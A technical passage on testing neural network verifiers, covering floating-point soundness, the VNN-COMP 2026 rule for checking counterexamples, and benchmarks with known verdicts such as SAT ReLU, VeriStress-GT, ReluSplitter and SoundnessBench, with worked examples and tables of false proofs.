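Szász and colleagues prove more generally that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness for current theoretically sound methods, such as interval analysis and its variants. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output even though the verifier itself computes in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain whatever the deployed program computes, in an environment that may vary from run to run.

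The five-term sum shows how a verifier can be correct in real arithmetic and still miss the result that a deployed program computes. Suppose an interval verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If it cancels 1 and −1 first, it obtains a very narrow interval around 3×10⁻⁸ and returns unsat. This is correct in real arithmetic, but the interval does not contain the −5×10⁻⁸ that a left-to-right program computes. If the verifier also adds from left to right, it obtains roughly [−5×10⁻⁸, 19×10⁻⁸], which contains all three results in the table, and it returns unknown. The outcome therefore depends on whether the verifier and the deployed program use the same order. Trying every order is not feasible, since there are more than 34 million ways to add ten different numbers in pairs.

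Szász and colleagues also argue that practical soundness is significantly harder to achieve computationally. They tested several well-known verifiers on networks built to behave differently depending on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and all of the verifiers were vulnerable. They conclude that none of the state-of-the-art verifiers they know of can guarantee the safety of a deployed network. Because they designed the networks to mislead verifiers, the experiment shows that false proofs are possible but not how often they would occur by accident.

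Some developers do claim floating-point soundness. The PyRAT team claims it without restriction in its tool description, reproduced in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The team's 2026 description limits the claim to "correctness and floating-point soundness on CPU". *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) explains that, for each operation, the tool computes a range that is certain to contain the real-number result, which makes it sound with respect to real arithmetic. Users can switch this mode off to save time, and it is not available on graphics processors. This is what Szász and colleagues call theoretical soundness, so the claim does not resolve their objection. It also may not cover all of PyRAT's 2026 competition results, because the team chose a machine with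 a graphics processor that year.

A few verifiers account for rounding in the network as well as in their own calculations. Murray compared one of them, ERAN's GPUPoly, with his own new certifier. In double precision, neither lost any results by accounting for rounding. In single precision, accounting for rounding reduced the share of images GPUPoly could verify from 97% to 90% on MNIST, and to almost none on the other four image networks. Murray's certifier kept at least 98% of its results on four networks and 77% on CIFAR-10. He proved the underlying theory in a proof assistant, but the certifier's results came from a separate, unverified Python implementation. The theory assumes that the processor rounds each operation separately, so it doesn't cover merged operations or special-purpose accelerators.

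Another approach is to write the network as a C program and verify it with tools made for ordinary software. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight such tools on 912 verification tasks. The results depended partly on how the tools modelled the mathematical library, which supplies functions such as the exponential. One tool, CBMC, wrongly reported 121 violations without a model of the library, 69 with a model of CORE-MATH and 25 with one of MUSL. Another, PeSCo, gave 10 false proofs without a model and 27 with MUSL. If a test network uses such functions, its author therefore needs to name the library too.

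### The competition's 2026 rule for counterexamples

The VNN-COMP organisers also have to decide which arithmetic counts when they check a submitted counterexample. Under the 2025 rules, they ignored any output values submitted with the input and recomputed the outputs with ONNX Runtime, a program that runs networks in the ONNX format. The rules did not specify which version of ONNX Runtime to use, and the organisers accepted small violations of the specification's constraints.

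Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance was a problem because relaxing the constraints can make an instance sat when it is unsat as written. In the earlier one-neuron network, h(x) = 0.95 − x for x above 0.9. If the region ends at 0.94995, the smallest value of h is 0.00005, and the property holds. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the input, a tool could submit x = 0.95005 as a counterexample, where h is −0.00005. One verifier could prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed one, and both would receive points for a correct answer.

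Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to satisfy the specification exactly. The single-precision number nearest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, which is outside a region that ends at 0.1, so a tool that returns a corner of the region as its counterexample may have to round inwards. The organisers then run the network on a CPU, even if the verifier used a GPU, with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12, and compare the outputs with the original constraints.

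| Input satisfies the specification | Reference output satisfies the description of a violation | Classification | Points | Refutes other tools' unsat verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly | exactly | correct | full | yes |
| exactly | only within 10⁻⁴ | correct with tolerance | full | no |
| exactly | not even within 10⁻⁴ | incorrect | penalty | no |
| not exactly | any | incorrect | penalty | no |

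In the example, x = 0.95005 is now an incorrect counterexample because it lies outside the region. The input x = 0.94995 lies inside, and h there is 0.00005, within 10⁻⁴ of a violation. A tool that submits it gets full points, but the verifier that returned unsat also keeps its points. Ladner and colleagues retained a tolerance for the output because a mathematically valid counterexample near the boundary may produce a slightly different output in ONNX Runtime than in the tool that found it. Without the tolerance, the tool would receive the heavy penalty for an incorrect result because of rounding alone.

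The rule prevents a counterexample to a relaxed version of the problem from refuting a correct proof of the original. But under it, the organisers also use the reference execution to check verdicts that most verifiers reach by reasoning about real arithmetic. Suppose ONNX Runtime added the five terms from left to right. A tool could submit that input, the reference output would be −5×10⁻⁸, and the organisers would count every unsat verdict as wrong, although the property holds in real arithmetic. The opposite can happen if the last term is −9×10⁻⁸ and the reference adds the small positive terms first. A genuine counterexample would then pass only with tolerance, and the organisers would not penalise a false proof.

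Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that such borderline cases remain and describe the rule as a compromise. Fixing the software makes the result reproducible for the competition, but it cannot make a borderline counterexample valid for every implementation. The hardware can still vary, because the check runs on the type of machine each team chose, and ONNX Runtime may use different routines on different processors. The check also does not test the program that a user will deploy.

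### What a test case has to state

A test case for a verifier therefore has to specify which arithmetic the sat or unsat verdict refers to, how far h is from zero, and which program and processor produced any computed output, in addition to the network and the property. If h is far from zero, the choice of arithmetic does not affect the verdict. The following table compares one of the earlier pooling cases with two cases built from the five-term sum, in which the region is a single input.

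| Test case | Exact h at the deciding input | Reference execution, single precision | Reference h | Verdict in real arithmetic | Verdict in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pooling, k = 2, s = 1, c = 0.75 | −0.25 | any order | −0.25 | sat | sat |
| five terms, last term −5×10⁻⁸ | 3×10⁻⁸ | left to right | −5×10⁻⁸ | unsat | sat |
| five terms, last term −9×10⁻⁸ | −1×10⁻⁸ | small positive terms first | 2.9×10⁻⁸ | sat | unsat |

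The pooling case is a good test of whether a verifier handles strides correctly, because rounding can't explain a wrong verdict. For the same reason, it can't show whether the verifier handles rounding correctly. Testing that requires cases with small margins, like those that made Troxell and colleagues concerned about numerical tolerances, and each case needs an expected verdict for the arithmetic that the verifier is supposed to cover. A verifier that is meant to be sound only in real arithmetic should not fail a test for returning unsat on the second case, although anyone who deploys a left-to-right program would still need to know about that result.

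Someone writing a sat case can run the counterexample on the deployed hardware and record the output. If the order of addition varies there, several runs will show roughly how much the output varies. A planted counterexample should violate the property by clearly more than that spread, unless the purpose is to test rounding. For an unsat case, the test writer needs the smallest exact value of h over the whole region and a bound on the deployed program's rounding error that is smaller than this value. Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding the problem altogether by restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are coarse enough, the program can round away any numerical error after each calculation, so the verifier and the deployed network compute exactly the same numbers.

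## Test instances whose answer follows from their construction

The pooling cases in the earlier table were small enough to check by hand, but a useful test suite also needs larger networks. A test author can know the correct verdict for a large network by constructing the network from a fact that determines the verdict. SAT ReLU starts from a logical formula whose answer is known, VeriStress-GT starts from a mathematical inequality, and ReluSplitter starts from another network's verdict.

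### SAT ReLU: logical formulas as networks

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester contributed SAT ReLU to VNN-COMP. In the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, he argues that verifiers can contain bugs like any other software, so they need tests with known verdicts. He starts from 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

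Manino generates 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas at random, with 2 to 100 variables and between one and five times as many clauses. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a ReLU network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons and two outputs. Each input ranges over [0, 1], where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. A counterexample must satisfy y₁ ≥ 1, which means that every clause is true, and y₂ ≤ 0, which means that every input is exactly 0 or 1. The correct verdict is therefore sat if the formula is satisfiable and unsat otherwise.

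Anyone can check a sat label by substituting the satisfying assignment into the formula. An unsat label is harder to justify, since a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, too many to try. But solvers for logical formulas are much more mature than neural network verifiers, and many can write a proof of unsatisfiability for a separate program to check. An unsat label established this way doesn't depend on any neural network verifier.

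### A worked encoding

The following encoding has the size that Manino gives, although his networks may use different weights. A variable x has the value x as a literal, and its negation has the value 1 − x. The outputs are

y₁ = 1 − (sum over all clauses of ReLU(1 − sum of the clause's literals)),

y₂ = sum over all variables of min(x, 1 − x).

When every variable is set to true or false, a clause subtracts 1 from y₁ if all its literals are false and 0 otherwise. Each clause needs one neuron, and each variable needs two because min(x, 1 − x) equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) on [0, 1].

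Take two variables, a and b, and the four clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b". They have two literals each instead of three, which keeps the example small. Each clause excludes one of the four possible assignments, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The clause neurons compute ReLU(1 − a − b), ReLU(b − a), ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(a + b − 1). Together with the four neurons for the variables, that makes eight, and the first output simplifies to

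y₁ = 1 − |a − b| − |a + b − 1|.

Without the last clause, setting both variables to true satisfies the formula. This gives a pair of test cases that differ in a single neuron.

| Input (a, b) | y₁ with four clauses | y₁ with three clauses | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

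At (0.5, 0.5) every literal has the value 0.5, so the two literals in each clause add up to 1 and y₁ equals 1 even though the formula is unsatisfiable. Only the constraint y₂ ≤ 0 rules out this point. A verifier that drops that constraint, perhaps because its parser mishandles "and", would return sat on this instance. With three literals per clause, setting every input to 0.5 gives y₁ = 1 for any formula.

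In the three-clause network, (1, 1) is the only counterexample, and it lies exactly on the boundary of both constraints. Every solution in this encoding does, because y₁ can't exceed 1 and y₂ can't fall below 0. A verifier therefore gives a false proof if it treats "≥" as ">", or if it counts the property as proven when its upper bound on y₁ is exactly 1.

Unsatisfiable formulas have no such near misses. At any input, the nearest true-or-false assignment violates some clause, and the literals of that clause add up to at most y₂, provided the clause does not repeat a variable. So y₁ ≤ y₂ everywhere, which means at least one of the two constraints fails by 0.5 or more, and rounding can't change the verdict. A sat label has no margin but needs none here, because the weights are small whole numbers. At an input of zeros and ones, every intermediate result is therefore a whole number that single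 precision represents exactly.

A tool can still miss the exact solution slightly. If it submits (0.99999, 0.99999) for the three-clause network, y₂ is 0.00002. Under the competition's 2026 rule, this counterexample counts as correct with tolerance, so the tool gets full points, but refuting another tool's false proof requires someone to submit (1, 1) itself.

### Which parts of a verifier the formulas reach

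A verifier can't prove the unsatisfiable cases by bounding each output separately. In this encoding, y₁ reaches 1 at the centre of the region and y₂ reaches 0 at its corners, so even exact bounds can't rule out either constraint. The usual linear relaxation also fails, because its upper bound for ReLU(2x − 1) on [0, 1] is x, which allows y₂ to be 0 at the centre, where y₁ is 1. The verifier has to split, so SAT ReLU provides the cases needed to validate its splitting code.

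SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, searches for a counterexample with PGD, computes bounds with auto_LiRPA, and then returns unsat or unknown. Because it does no splitting, it should return unknown for every unsatisfiable formula on networks encoded like the example, and an unsat verdict would be suspicious even if it were correct.

The satisfiable cases can also defeat a simple attack. Suppose a search on the three-clause network takes small steps to reduce the larger constraint violation. If a and b both start below 0.5, the search ends at (0.25, 0.25), where each constraint is off by 0.5 and every small step makes one of them worse. If both start above 0.5, it reaches (1, 1). A formula with many variables and few solutions has many more places where the search can get stuck, so a successful attack is less likely to mask a faulty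 bound computation. Formulas with few clauses per variable are much easier because they usually have many solutions.

The benchmark's networks have no pooling or convolution and only one layer of ReLUs, so a verifier could handle all 100 formulas correctly and still contain the average-pooling error.

### SAT ReLU in the competition

The 2025 competition already used SAT ReLU, which Kaulen and colleagues list among nnenum's benchmarks. In 2026 all thirteen tools entered it, with about 100 seconds per instance. Although the answers were known, the organisers still relied on the competition's usual cross-checking. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore using known answers as ground truth in future.

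Labels would make each penalty easier to interpret. The competition's penalty table counts incorrect results and missing counterexamples together, but these are very different faults to a user.

| Label | Tool's verdict | Submitted counterexample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| sat | unsat | none | false proof |
| sat | sat | invalid or missing | correct verdict without valid support |
| unsat | sat | invalid or missing | false alarm |
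| unsat | sat | valid | probably a mistake in the label or the network file |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v received no penalties in the regular track, which included SAT ReLU. They may still have left some formulas unsettled, because timeouts carry no penalty. CORA received one penalty in the whole track and SuperSimple received 14, so on SAT ReLU the organisers penalised at most one false proof from CORA and at most 14 from SuperSimple.

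The organisers credited Agate with 254 unsat verdicts in the regular track but no counterexamples, which is consistent with the bug its developer reported. The penalty for a correct sat verdict with an invalid counterexample was 150 points, the same as for a false proof.

### Provably robust instances

Troxell and colleagues built VeriStress-GT to generate instances whose correct verdict is unsat, and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They started with unsat because attacks often find violations quickly, whereas a proof has to cover the whole region. Each of the framework's nine constructions has settings that make the verifier's task harder without changing the answer. Two of the constructions use attention, the mechanism by which transformer networks weigh the parts of an input against each other.

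| Construction | Why the property holds |
|---|---|
| Exact radius | a solver computes the distance to the nearest counterexample, and the region stops short of it |
| Constant on a box | the first layers map the whole region to one point, so the later layers always receive the same input |
| Mutually exclusive activation patterns | neurons come in pairs, and at least one of each pair is always active |
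| Input corners | a convex function on a box is largest at a corner, and the author evaluates all the corners |
| Contractive convolutional network | every layer shrinks the difference between two inputs by at least a fixed factor |
| Paired biases | two neurons share an input but one has a larger bias, so their difference is never negative |
| Softmax attention with fixed order | the perturbation is too small to reorder the attention scores or to move the output into another class |
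| Linear attention with a dominant key | one part of the input receives nearly all the weight, so the output stays close to its value |
| Polynomial network | a numerical search finds no point of the decision boundary inside the region |

The paired neurons show how a short proof can be hard for a verifier to find. Let x range over [−1, 1], and let the inputs of two ReLUs be 0.1 + x and 0.1 − x. The two inputs add up to 0.2, so the larger one is at least 0.1. If the network's score for the correct class is the larger of the two ReLU outputs, and every other class scores zero, the property holds with a margin of 0.1. But each ReLU's input ranges from −0.9 to 1.1, so a verifier that bounds the two separately must allow for both being inactive at once. The full construction takes the minimum over up to 128 such pairs, each in its own direction of a 100-dimensional input. With a limit of ten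 minutes per instance, PyRAT proved all 14 instances, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2.

The constant-on-a-box construction starts with the function t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β), which equals t whenever x lies between α and β. A test writer can then attach a network of any depth, because its input over that region is always t. The resulting instances were easy for the verifiers that supported them, because the first two ReLUs are visibly inactive over the whole region. α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and PyRAT each proved all five instances in a few seconds on average, so depth alone is a poor indicator of how hard a test case is.

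Troxell and colleagues measure difficulty more directly by computing five quantities for each instance, including the fraction of neurons that could be either active or inactive and the looseness of plain interval bounds. A test author can use these to check which part of a verifier a case is likely to exercise. For example, the input-corner networks behave almost linearly inside the region, but their interval bounds become very loose as the slopes grow, so these cases mainly test the bounds.

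Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 instances, using only CPUs. Since every label was unsat, any sat verdict counted as wrong.

| Verifier | Unsat (correct) | Sat (wrong) | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

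VeriStress-GT attributes many of the eight wrong verdicts mainly to numerical tolerances. For instance, several verifiers reported violations when the region extended to 99.9% of the exact distance to the nearest counterexample. As in the earlier one-neuron example, a verifier that accepts outputs within a small tolerance of a violation can return sat this close to the boundary even though the property holds. VeriStress-GT counts that verdict as an error, while the competition could give it full points. Whether the verdict is a fault in the verifier depends on the arithmetic and tolerance specified in its written requirements.

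Some of these labels are more reliable than others. A few lines of algebra prove the label for the paired neurons. The exact-radius label depends on a mixed-integer solver, which normally works in floating point with its own tolerances, so an instance at 99.99% of the radius tests the solver as well as the verifier.

The polynomial networks have the weakest labels. Troxell and colleagues search for the decision boundary from 50 random starting points and keep the instance if the search fails. A failed search, like a failed attack, does not prove the label correct. α,β-CROWN later proved 16 of the 22 polynomial instances, but none of the five verifiers proved the other six. A sat verdict on one of those six might be correct, so their expected verdicts are best treated as provisional.

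### A false proof from the last item in a list

Only instances whose correct verdict is sat can expose a false proof. Troxell and colleagues found one only after they reversed the exact-radius construction by making the region larger than the distance to the nearest counterexample, so that the correct verdict was sat. An open-source verifier, which they leave unnamed because of anonymous peer review, returned unsat.

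The fault was in how the program handled "or". An image classifier is not robust if the second class overtakes the correct one, or the third does, and so on. A verifier can check these alternatives one at a time, but it should return unsat only if all of them are impossible. An early step that called a mixed-integer solver appeared to return the result for the last alternative it had checked. If the second class could overtake the correct one but the last class could not, the verdict was unsat. The developers have since corrected this, and the program now returns sat as soon as it finds one possible alternative, and unsat only after it has excluded them all.

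The error appeared only when this early step was switched on, an alternative before the last was possible, and the last was not. The exact-radius networks had five classes, which gives four alternatives. Just beyond the exact radius, usually only one of them is possible. If that one is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the faulty step returns the wrong answer three times out of four. A test author can deliberately test for the fault with four versions of one instance, each with the possible alternative in a different position.

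An attack can also hide this fault, especially in a large region with many counterexamples. A region whose radius is slightly larger than the exact one contains only a small pocket of them. With this construction, a test author knows the answer and can also limit how much the attack hides by choosing the region's size.

### ReluSplitter: harder versions of existing instances

ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, takes an existing network and property. According to Ladner and colleagues, it destabilises neurons to produce an equivalent network on which the property is harder to verify. A neuron is stable if it is always active or always inactive across the input region, so the verifier can treat it as linear. An unstable neuron is active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others, so the verifier has to relax it or split on it.

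An algebraic identity shows why this need not change the function. For any numbers z and t,

ReLU(z) = ReLU(t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z)).

The sum t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) always equals z. If z is greater than t, the second inner ReLU is zero and the sum is t + (z − t) = z. If z is smaller than t, the first is zero and the sum is t − (t − z) = z. Suppose z ranges from 1 to 3, so that the original neuron is always active. With t = 2, the two inner neurons have inputs between −1 and 1, so both are unstable. At z = 2 the original output is exactly 2, but a linear relaxation that treats the inner neurons separately allows anything from 1.5 to 2.5. After twenty such replacements, a verifier that has to split on each of them could face about a million branches.

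The function stays the same, so the correct verdict does too. This gives ground truth only if someone already knew the verdict on the original instance. Troxell and colleagues also say that the method inherits its labels, and add that it varies only one source of difficulty.

The competition's version has 120 instances, made from ACAS Xu and three sets of image classifiers. The time limit for each generated instance is three times that of its original. If the original is sat, the label is secure because the old counterexample can be run through the new network. An unsat label usually comes from other verifiers. On the 186 ACAS Xu instances in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each proved 139 and refuted 47 without a penalty. Their agreement is good evidence for the 139 unsat verdicts, but they are the kind of tools that the benchmark is supposed to test. Some possible originals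 have no verdict. MNIST_fc, another of the sources, has 90 instances, and the most successful verifier in Troxell and colleagues' runs settled only 47 within six minutes each.

ReluSplitter can reveal verifier mistakes even when the original instance has no label. The original and the harder version must have the same answer, so a verifier that returns sat for one and unsat for the other has made a mistake. The tester can then run the counterexample through both networks to find out which verdict was wrong. Software testers call this kind of comparison metamorphic testing. It misses a verifier that gives the same wrong verdict twice, and it gives no result if the harder version times out.

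The equivalence holds in real arithmetic, but in single precision the extra additions and subtractions introduce further rounding errors. With t = 1, for example, an original value of 4×10⁻⁸ becomes about 6×10⁻⁸. If the original property holds only by a very small margin, its label may be wrong for the program that runs the new network.

To avoid originals with unknown answers, a test author could apply ReluSplitter to an instance whose answer is known independently, such as a SAT ReLU network or a small pooling case. The new instance would be harder than the original, and its answer would be just as certain in real arithmetic.

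### Synthetic networks and networks in use

An engineer may object that nobody deploys networks that encode logic puzzles. Trained networks have different weights, more layers and less regular structure, so a verifier's record on SAT ReLU may be a poor guide to its performance on an aircraft controller. If a failure appears only with extreme weights, such as the slopes of up to a million in some input-corner networks, the developer may reasonably give it low priority.

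The usual reply is that fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs, also uses many inputs unlike anything a user would enter. Compiler developers fuzz with random programs that no programmer would write, and the bugs they find can also affect ordinary code. This reply is largely right for soundness. A soundness claim covers every network within the verifier's stated scope, so a single synthetic instance is enough to refute it. For example, a specially constructed instance exposed the faulty "or", but properties with several alternatives are routine, since almost every robustness property for a classifier with more than two classes has them.

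The comparison with fuzzing is weaker when a verifier passes, because random testing is convincing partly for covering many different inputs, while 100 formulas encoded in the same way repeat much the same structure. A pass is also a poor guide to how many real instances the verifier could settle. Troxell and colleagues ran the same five verifiers on oval21, a set of 30 instances with trained image classifiers. Marabou, which had proved only 2 of the 14 instances with paired neurons, settled 20 of the 30, more than any other verifier. PyRAT had proved all 14 but settled only 8 of the 30. The time limits were different, but the reversal is too large to predict performance on trained networks from this construction alone.

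Some realistic networks can also have known answers, because the exact-radius method works on a trained ReLU network as long as a solver can finish the calculation. It gives both a sat and an unsat case for the same network. Network size limits the method. Troxell and colleagues used it on networks with 50 inputs and at most 100 neurons in each hidden layer, whereas the largest image classifier in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters. For networks between these sizes, a test author can give up the unsat labels and train a counterexample into the network, as SoundnessBench does.

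## Test instances with planted, hidden counterexamples

To build SoundnessBench, Zhou and colleagues chose inputs in advance and trained networks to misclassify them. The label of such an instance needs no proof because the test author already has a counterexample. The hard part is training a network that makes this one mistake but otherwise looks robust to an attack search.

### Why the counterexample must be hidden

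As with the pooling cases, an attack that finds the counterexample settles the instance before the verifier computes any bounds. A planted counterexample therefore tests the bounds only if the attack misses it.

A network with three neurons shows what such a counterexample can look like. Take C = [0, 1] and

h(x) = 0.1 + 0.1x − 209 · (ReLU(x − 0.989) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.99) + ReLU(x − 0.991)).

The three ReLUs cut a narrow dip into a straight line. The dip begins at x = 0.989, reaches its lowest point at x = 0.99, where h is −0.01, and ends at x = 0.991. Everywhere else, h is at least 0.1 and slopes down towards x = 0. An attack that starts outside the dip therefore ends at x = 0, where the property holds, unless one of its steps lands in the dip. A random start lands in the dip with probability 0.002, so twenty starts all miss it about 96% of the time.

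Suppose the verifier has the region-shrinking fault described earlier, this time shrinking the region by 5%, to [0.025, 0.975]. The attack probably finds nothing, the bounding code covers only the straight line, and the verifier returns unsat. A tester who knows about x = 0.99 recognises at once that the proof is false. The same 5% fault went unnoticed in the earlier one-neuron example, where the counterexamples were less concentrated. A sound verifier that splits on the neurons can handle the dip easily, since h is linear on each side of 0.99 and a solver can return that point.

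A thousand random starts would miss this dip only about 13% of the time, so one input is not enough to hide a counterexample from a search this large. With 25 inputs and a dip equally narrow in each, the chance that a random start lands inside falls below 10⁻⁶⁷. But attacks also follow slopes, and an ordinary trained network may well slope towards its errors, so the training has to remove those slopes.

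### Training a network to hide its mistake

To build each network, Zhou and colleagues first generate 20 random inputs, with every coordinate between −1 and 1, and randomly assign each input to one of two classes. The region around an input allows each coordinate to change by at most ε, which is 0.2 or 0.5, and no two regions overlap. In ten of the regions, they choose a point to become the counterexample by moving every coordinate of the input up or down by 98% to 100% of ε. The point is therefore close to a corner of the region, and a region with 25 coordinates has about 34 million corners.

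The training then minimises the sum of two losses. The first makes the planted point a real counterexample. If the lead is the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score at that point, the loss is

max(0, 0.01 − lead).

This loss is zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, would keep decreasing as the lead grew, and Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead makes the counterexample easier for attacks to find.

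The second loss comes from adversarial training, a standard way to make networks robust. In every epoch, or pass through the data, a PGD attack searches all 20 regions for the inputs on which the network does worst, and training pushes the network towards the correct class on those inputs. This conflicts with the first loss, which trains the network to make an error inside one of the same regions. A network that learned to resist the latest attack often failed again on inputs from earlier epochs. Zhou and colleagues solved this by keeping each region's attack results from the last 300 epochs in a sliding window and averaging the loss over all of them. Training lasts 5,000 epochs, and each attack uses up to 150 random starts of 150 steps.

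To measure how much each technique contributes, they trained a small convolutional network five times in each of four settings. The table gives the average number of planted counterexamples, out of ten, that stayed hidden.

| ε | Input channels | Margin loss, window of 300 | Cross-entropy instead of margin loss | Margin loss, window of 100 | Margin loss, window of 1 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
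| 0.2 | 1 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 10.0 | 1.2 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5.8 | 0 | 6.6 | 0 |

The method fails completely without a long window. The window's exact length matters less, since 100 epochs did better than 300 in one setting. The networks in the published benchmark have 9, 9, 10 and 8 hidden counterexamples in these four settings, above the average in three of them. A tester who repeats the method should therefore expect to train several networks and keep the best.

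### The filter and the decoys

After training, Zhou and colleagues attack every region again, much harder, first with PGD using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and then with AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods. If any attack finds a violation, they drop the instance. Of 260 planted counterexamples, 206 remained. The remaining counterexamples are spread unevenly over the 26 networks. At least seven are in each of 22 networks, but one network with average pooling has none, and another pooling network and a sigmoid network have one each.

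For two of the networks, they also estimated the distance from the planted points to the nearest correctly classified input. This averaged 2.6×10⁻⁴ for a pooling network with ε = 0.5 and 7.3×10⁻⁴ for a vision transformer with ε = 0.2. (A vision transformer relates patches of an image to each other through attention.) In the pooling network, the misclassified region therefore extends on average about ε/2000 from the planted point in its narrowest direction.

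Rounding error could again be a concern with pockets this small. A lead of 0.01 is a hundred times the competition's output tolerance and should be well above the rounding error of networks this small. However, the filter only checks that the wrong class wins, not by how much. Anyone validating a tool with these instances should record each instance's lead and set aside those with tiny leads.

Each network also comes with ten regular instances, 260 in all, whose regions contain no planted counterexample. They are included so that developers cannot assume every instance is violated. They have no ground truth, because the only evidence that their properties hold is that attacks failed, so a tester cannot mark an unsat verdict as right or wrong. Only the 206 violated instances have an expected verdict, and it is always sat. A validation suite therefore still needs unsat cases from other sources,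 such as the constructions behind SAT ReLU and VeriStress-GT.

The networks are small, with 10 to 75 inputs, but cover nine architectures, including some with pooling, tanh and sigmoid functions, and attention. Zhou and colleagues kept them small because most verifiers would time out on larger networks or reject the file, and neither outcome exposes an error in the bounds.

### The false proofs it exposed

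Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers in seven configurations, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two configurations each, one that splits on neurons and one that splits the input region. They ran PyRAT in its default mode and Marabou in its 2023 and 2024 competition versions. Verifiers gave false proofs for five of the 26 networks. The counts below are calculated from the percentages the paper reports.

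| Network | Hidden counter-examples | α,β-CROWN, neurons | α,β-CROWN, inputs | NeuralSAT, neurons | NeuralSAT, inputs | Marabou 2023 | PyRAT and Marabou 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| average pooling, ε = 0.2, 3 channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| average pooling, ε = 0.5, 1 channel | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| tanh, ε = 0.2, 3 channels | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| vision transformer, ε = 0.2, 1 channel | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | unsupported |
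| vision transformer, ε = 0.2, 3 channels | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | unsupported |

The false proofs produced by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT all come from the stride error in the pooling code of auto_LiRPA, the library they share. Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the error, and both verifiers now include the fix.

The two other pooling networks did not expose the fault. One had no hidden counterexamples left after the filter. The other had ten, but α,β-CROWN with neuron splitting found seven of them and correctly returned sat, even though it used the same faulty library. This is the masking effect from the one-neuron example, occurring in a working verifier. A test can easily miss a fault even when the network contains the layer that triggers it.

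Chance played little part in the false proofs. Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with five random seeds on two pooling networks, and it produced the same false proofs on one network with every seed. The share of counterexamples it found on the other network varied between 56% and 67%, because its attack starts from random points.

The cause of Marabou's 29 false proofs remains unknown. Its developers suspect a problem in how it uses the quadratic programming part of the Gurobi solver. DelBugV, a program by Elsaleh and Katz, shrinks a network until only the part that triggers a bug remains. It might help to find the cause, and SoundnessBench supplies the kind of failing case it needs. The 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proof on the tanh network, but it no longer accepts vision transformers, so these tests can't show whether that fault has been fixed.

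The same faults made verifiers look stronger on the regular instances, and without the planted counterexamples a reader would have taken the results as signs of better bounds. Marabou 2023 claimed to prove all 20 regular instances of the vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none. On the pooling networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT claimed to prove 70% to 75% of the regular instances, while PyRAT and Marabou claimed none. Marabou's claims on transformers in the 2023 competition had looked equally impressive before the organisers learned that they were unsound.

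PyRAT is the only one of the four verifiers without a false proof in any version, but this is weaker evidence of soundness than it seems. PyRAT could read 186 of the 206 violated instances and reached no verdict on any of them. It also proved no regular instances on the pooling and tanh networks, so its bounds there may have been too loose to prove anything. The lack of false proofs is stronger evidence on the fully connected networks, where PyRAT proved between 15% and 45% of the regular instances and none of the violated ones. A test report should therefore give the number of verdicts a verifier reached on each type of network next to its number of false proofs.

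### SoundnessBench in the competition

By 2025, the regular track of VNN-COMP included a version of SoundnessBench. It filled a gap that the α,β-CROWN team had acknowledged in its own vision transformer benchmark. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, the team explains that it removed most images with known counterexamples from that benchmark, which may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers, and refers readers to the work on SoundnessBench.

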